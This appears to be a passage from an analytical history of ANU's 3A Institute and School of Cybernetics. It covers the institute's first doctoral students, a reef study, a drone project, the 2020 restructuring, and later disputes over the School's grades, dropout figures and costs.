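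### Five doctoral students

On 27 July 2020, ten days after the first class graduated, five of its 16 members started doctorates at the institute. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *The 3Ai PhD sculpting a landscape of practice* names them as Sam Backwell, Charlotte Bradley, Tom Chan, Danny Bettay and Kathy Reid, whose SenseBreast project had drawn press coverage the year before.

They were to spend their first year as a group, reading the intellectual histories of several fields and learning research methods from computing, engineering, environmental science, social science and the humanities. They would also study the institute's own framework, which staff were still developing. Staff placed it above and across the "abstraction layers" of existing disciplines. An abstraction layer is a level of description that lets specialists ignore the levels below it, as a programmer can ignore the circuits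 in a chip. The framework was meant to let practitioners question existing cyber-physical systems or design new ones. The five would then draw up an agenda for the new branch of engineering and spend the remaining years testing it on real systems with partners outside the institute.

Doctoral students normally join a field with an existing literature and examiners who know it. These five had to help create the field first, which made the planned three years look optimistic. The college listed the degree as taking four. The ANU School of Cybernetics, which took over the programme, received its first theses only in 2025, according to its *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025). The first two graduates, whom the School celebrated in *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026), were not among the original five. A profile listed in the School's *How do Australians use AI?* shows that Bettay was still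 a candidate in May 2026, nearly six years after starting. Leave, part-time study or the pandemic may explain some of the delay.

According to the university guide TopUniversities, students can enter the doctorate only through the School's own master's degree. This gives all candidates a common grounding, but researchers trained elsewhere must take a degree in the School's approach before they can question it in a thesis.

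### A reef and a drone

Bell had put teaching ahead of case studies in 2018, but the institute kept doing research. Late that year it approached the Australian Institute of Marine Science, which monitors the Great Barrier Reef, and offered to study the autonomous systems the marine scientists were planning. Research fellow Zena Assaad gave this account in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cyber Physical Systems in Practice* (2020).

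The reef's marine park is the size of Italy, and people still collected and processed most of the data by hand. This was slow and expensive, and safety limited where they could work. The marine institute wanted autonomous vehicles to do much more of the collecting, above and below the water, without any increase in human involvement. It aimed to produce twice as much information a year, in half the time and at half the unit cost, which would keep total spending about the same.

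The 3A Institute wanted to know how people design, build and manage such systems. Its researchers studied how people saw the role of technology in marine science, and found that these perceptions can change with experience. Assaad doesn't say how many people they asked or whether experience made them more or less trusting. In June 2020, about eighteen months after the first approach, the project was "still at an early stage". All three targets measure efficiency, and the institute had been arguing that efficiency alone is a poor measure of success. Assaad doesn't raise this point, but it would have made the targets a good subject for the institute. A researcher might have asked, for example, what a diver notices that an underwater glider would miss.

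The institute's project on unmanned vehicles was smaller, but the staff published much more about how they did it. The project began with a blog article on building a drone that uses computer vision to follow a person. The article gave few reasons for its design choices and little information on safety, so the staff decided to build a similar drone and record every decision as they went. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Investigating autonomous capabilities for unmanned vehicles* (2020), based on notes by the research assistant Katrina Ashton, describes the project through several changes of plan.

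The staff soon realised that testing the drone on a person was far too dangerous, so they had it follow a small wheeled robot. They could not use a ready-made object detector to find the robot, so they had to photograph it, label the pictures and retrain an existing detector on them. They got the vision working without flight, then did much of their testing in simulation, and finally flew the drone. Beginners crash drones easily in a small space, so the staff moved the teaching part of the project into simulation and added an exercise in which the ground robot avoids obstacles.

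They found that a detector that is fast enough may be less accurate or take up too much storage, and that the choice may come down to which trained models are available and will run on the hardware. Communication between the drone's parts was hard to simulate realistically, and the difference in performance between simulation and reality could be considerable in a system that has to react immediately. This is a slight problem for the teaching plan, since students working only in simulation would miss one of the project's main lessons.

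The staff also learned how many decisions go into even a simple system, and how long it takes to write down the reasons for them. Small settings were especially hard to justify. This matters for assurance because an investigator who wants to know why a drone hit someone may need the reason for a number that an engineer picked in a few seconds. The staff published no measure of how well the drone performed, and said the insights mattered more than the machine. They had started the project without a use for the drone in mind, which is odd for an institute that would tell its students to ask first why a system exists. They then began turning the project into a two-week skills course for the master's degree.

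### A new practice or an old one?

An experienced safety engineer would find little in the drone project that was new or open to dispute. In the June 2020 essay that compared the institute's goal to a cake, Daniell left open whether such work would amount to a new discipline or "just another turn of system science".

Daniell approached the question through history, comparing three small groups whose members came from different fields. The Macy conferences were American meetings of the 1940s and 1950s where, in her account, Norbert Wiener developed his theory of cybernetics. The analogies between people and machines discussed there later shaped computer science and robotics. A French circle called the Group of Ten included more philosophers and politicians, and was more interested in how living things sustain and reproduce themselves. The Club of Rome studied the limits to growth, and its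 thinking led to ecological economics. Daniell concluded that "it matters who is in the room" because a discipline keeps the values of its first members.

The comparison supports the institute's care in choosing staff and students. It is weaker evidence that the institute would succeed, because Daniell picked groups that had become influential, and many others must have been forgotten. It also can't distinguish a new practice from the revival of an old one. One fair test would be whether the institute's graduates can do something that a good systems engineer cannot. Neither the reef study nor the drone project had shown this by mid-2020.

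Within months the institute was preparing to take its name from cybernetics, the first of these traditions and already part of the master's degree title. In the 2022 interview reprinted by ANU School of Cybernetics, Bell said that her interest in whole systems had led her back to the Macy conferences, whose members had argued for years about how people and computers should live together. They wanted to keep computing from adding to the kind of destruction they had seen in the Second World War. Some went on to work on AI, she said, and others to build much of Silicon Valley, study organisations in Britain or make art with computers. She also admired cybernetics as a durable idea that other people could still reinterpret.

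By adopting cybernetics, the institute gained a name for its work, which it had lacked for three years, along with a history and distinguished predecessors. The name also made the work harder to present as new, because a school named after a science of the 1940s looks more like Daniell's "another turn" than a radical departure. Bell, however, wanted to rethink the field for this century, not just revive it.

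### The reorganisation of 2020

The institute became a school when it did largely because ANU was short of money. In December 2018 the university's council had approved A$350 million over 15 years to expand engineering and computing. By mid-2020 ANU was forecasting a deficit of A$219 million for the year, before investment returns, and it needed to cut A$103 million a year from 2021. The college's budget for 2021 was A$53.3 million, about A$13 million less than it had been promised under the expansion plan. Schmidt and Huntington consulted four outside advisers, including David Thodey, the chair of CSIRO, who recommended radical change.

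On 15 October, Huntington proposed restructuring the ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science in its *Managing Change Proposal* (2020). The college received 97 responses in about two weeks and confirmed most of the proposal on 11 November in its *Change Implementation Plan* (2020). The plan abolished four research schools and three innovation institutes and replaced them with schools of Computing, Engineering and Cybernetics. The ANU School of Cybernetics says the 3A Institute "graduated" into a school. The college called this "disestablishment", but promised to preserve the institute's "hard-won capabilities" inside the new School.

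The college had conceived its innovation institutes as start-ups with a finite lifetime, so the 3A Institute could not have stayed as it was indefinitely. The Cyber Institute, another of the three, fared much worse. It did not earn enough to cover its costs, and the college had already reduced it to a virtual institute in July. Huntington's proposal credited the 3A Institute with strong interest in its courses, emerging research income from outside the main competitive grants, a good fit with ANU's diversity goals and "brand and reputational success". It gave no figures for the institute's income or costs. ANU had also made continued investment in the innovation institutes a condition of the college's budget, which must have helped the 3A Institute.

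All the institute's staff moved to the School of Cybernetics at their existing levels, with Bell as director. The School gained new senior posts in systems and design, while the college planned to cut up to 11 continuing academic posts elsewhere. A group within the School kept the 3A name and the job of completing the new branch of engineering. It also hoped to help set up similar courses around the world. A systems group would build on ANU's long record in systems thinking. The college justified a design group by arguing that "We can build it, but should we?" is a design question. The institute had already been asking much the same question under the heading of autonomy.

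The School dates its founding to 1 January 2021. It kept the master's degree, the doctorate and the six sets of questions. It was also a permanent part of the university and no longer an innovation institute, the type of body to which the 2017 rule requiring financial sustainability had applied.

The master's degree has lasted well beyond its experimental years, and in 2025 it passed a review and won accreditation for another five years. The School's announcement included a comment it had selected from the review, that the course was "absolutely exemplary", but did not give the reviewers' names or criteria.

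### Grades, completions and costs

Also in 2025, a whistleblower warned ANU's academic board about the School's marking. The Hare Report later published figures in which 91% of all grades since 2019 were high distinctions, the top grade. Woroni, with figures up to 2024, reported that another 7% were distinctions and 2% were credits. Nobody had failed or received a bare pass, and all 16 members of the first class had earned high distinctions.

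ANU told Woroni that small cohorts "often have higher grades". The institute had chosen its first students carefully and given them close attention, so good results were likely. But small numbers alone could explain only one unusually good class, and these grades cover six years. Either careful selection or generous marking could produce them, and outsiders could distinguish the two only by reading the students' work.

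The accounts are also less independent than they look. Julie Hare wrote both the article in The Hare Report and the *Australian Financial Review* coverage on which Woroni relied. In December 2025, Woroni's *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics* stated that the School had the highest staff-to-student ratio on campus and that all its students held A$34,000 scholarships. Woroni softened several claims in January 2026, changing these two to "among the highest" and "most". It also removed a complaint about students staying on for further study, but kept the grade figures.

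In August 2025 Fenwicke, the editor of Region Canberra, filed *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board* (2025), a request for the board's communications about whether to investigate. In November ANU sent a notice of practical refusal, which gives an applicant the chance to narrow a request before the agency refuses it. ANU received no reply within 14 days and treated the request as withdrawn, so it released none of the records, which might have settled the matter.

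The Hare Report counts 89 graduates among 121 people who had enrolled since 2019, and calls this a 30 per cent dropout rate. The other 32 people are 26 per cent of the total, and some of them may not have dropped out. The same article mentions 15 students enrolled at the time of writing and eight more who were active but not enrolled that semester. If the 121 includes those 23, only nine people had left without a degree, or about one in eleven of those whose studies had ended.

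According to confidential documents that The Hare Report obtained, the School cost about A$7 million to run in 2023 and brought in A$258,000 from fees, philanthropy and research. It had the equivalent of 28.2 full-time students, so costs were A$237,000 per student and revenue was A$9,000. The documents contain discrepancies, which The Hare Report's sources attributed mostly to rounding. The main figures agree if the unrounded cost was about A$6.7 million. The School of Music lost about A$22,000 per student, while the School of Computing made a surplus of A$24 million.

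Dividing the School's costs by its number of students overstates the cost of teaching them, because those costs include research and work with outside organisations. Scholarships and fee waivers would partly explain the low revenue. Even allowing generously for these factors, the School was earning only a small fraction of what it spent. The documents cover only one year, well after the institute had become a school, so they don't show what the institute cost between 2017 and 2020.

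The Hare Report is openly hostile to the School. It reported Bell's suspension in January 2026 over misconduct allegations, but left out that an independent investigation had cleared her in March. Future Campus' *The Week That Was* (2026) had reported that the investigator found all three allegations unsubstantiated, and that ANU reinstated her the next day. This doesn't affect the financial documents, but it is a reason to read the article's commentary with care.

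The article also includes a response to the financial criticism from an unnamed former senior ANU academic, who explained that the university budgets by college, so Computing's surplus can support a school that makes a loss. The academic added that universities are not-for-profit and may have strategic reasons to run such a school, in this case to attract more master's and research students from a range of disciplines.

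That is a reasonable way to run a university, and few people would want one that taught only profitable subjects. But in 2020 the college judged the Cyber Institute on its own finances and wound it down for earning too little. To justify treating Cybernetics differently, ANU would need to point to benefits other than income, such as what the graduates went on to do or whether other universities took up the new discipline.
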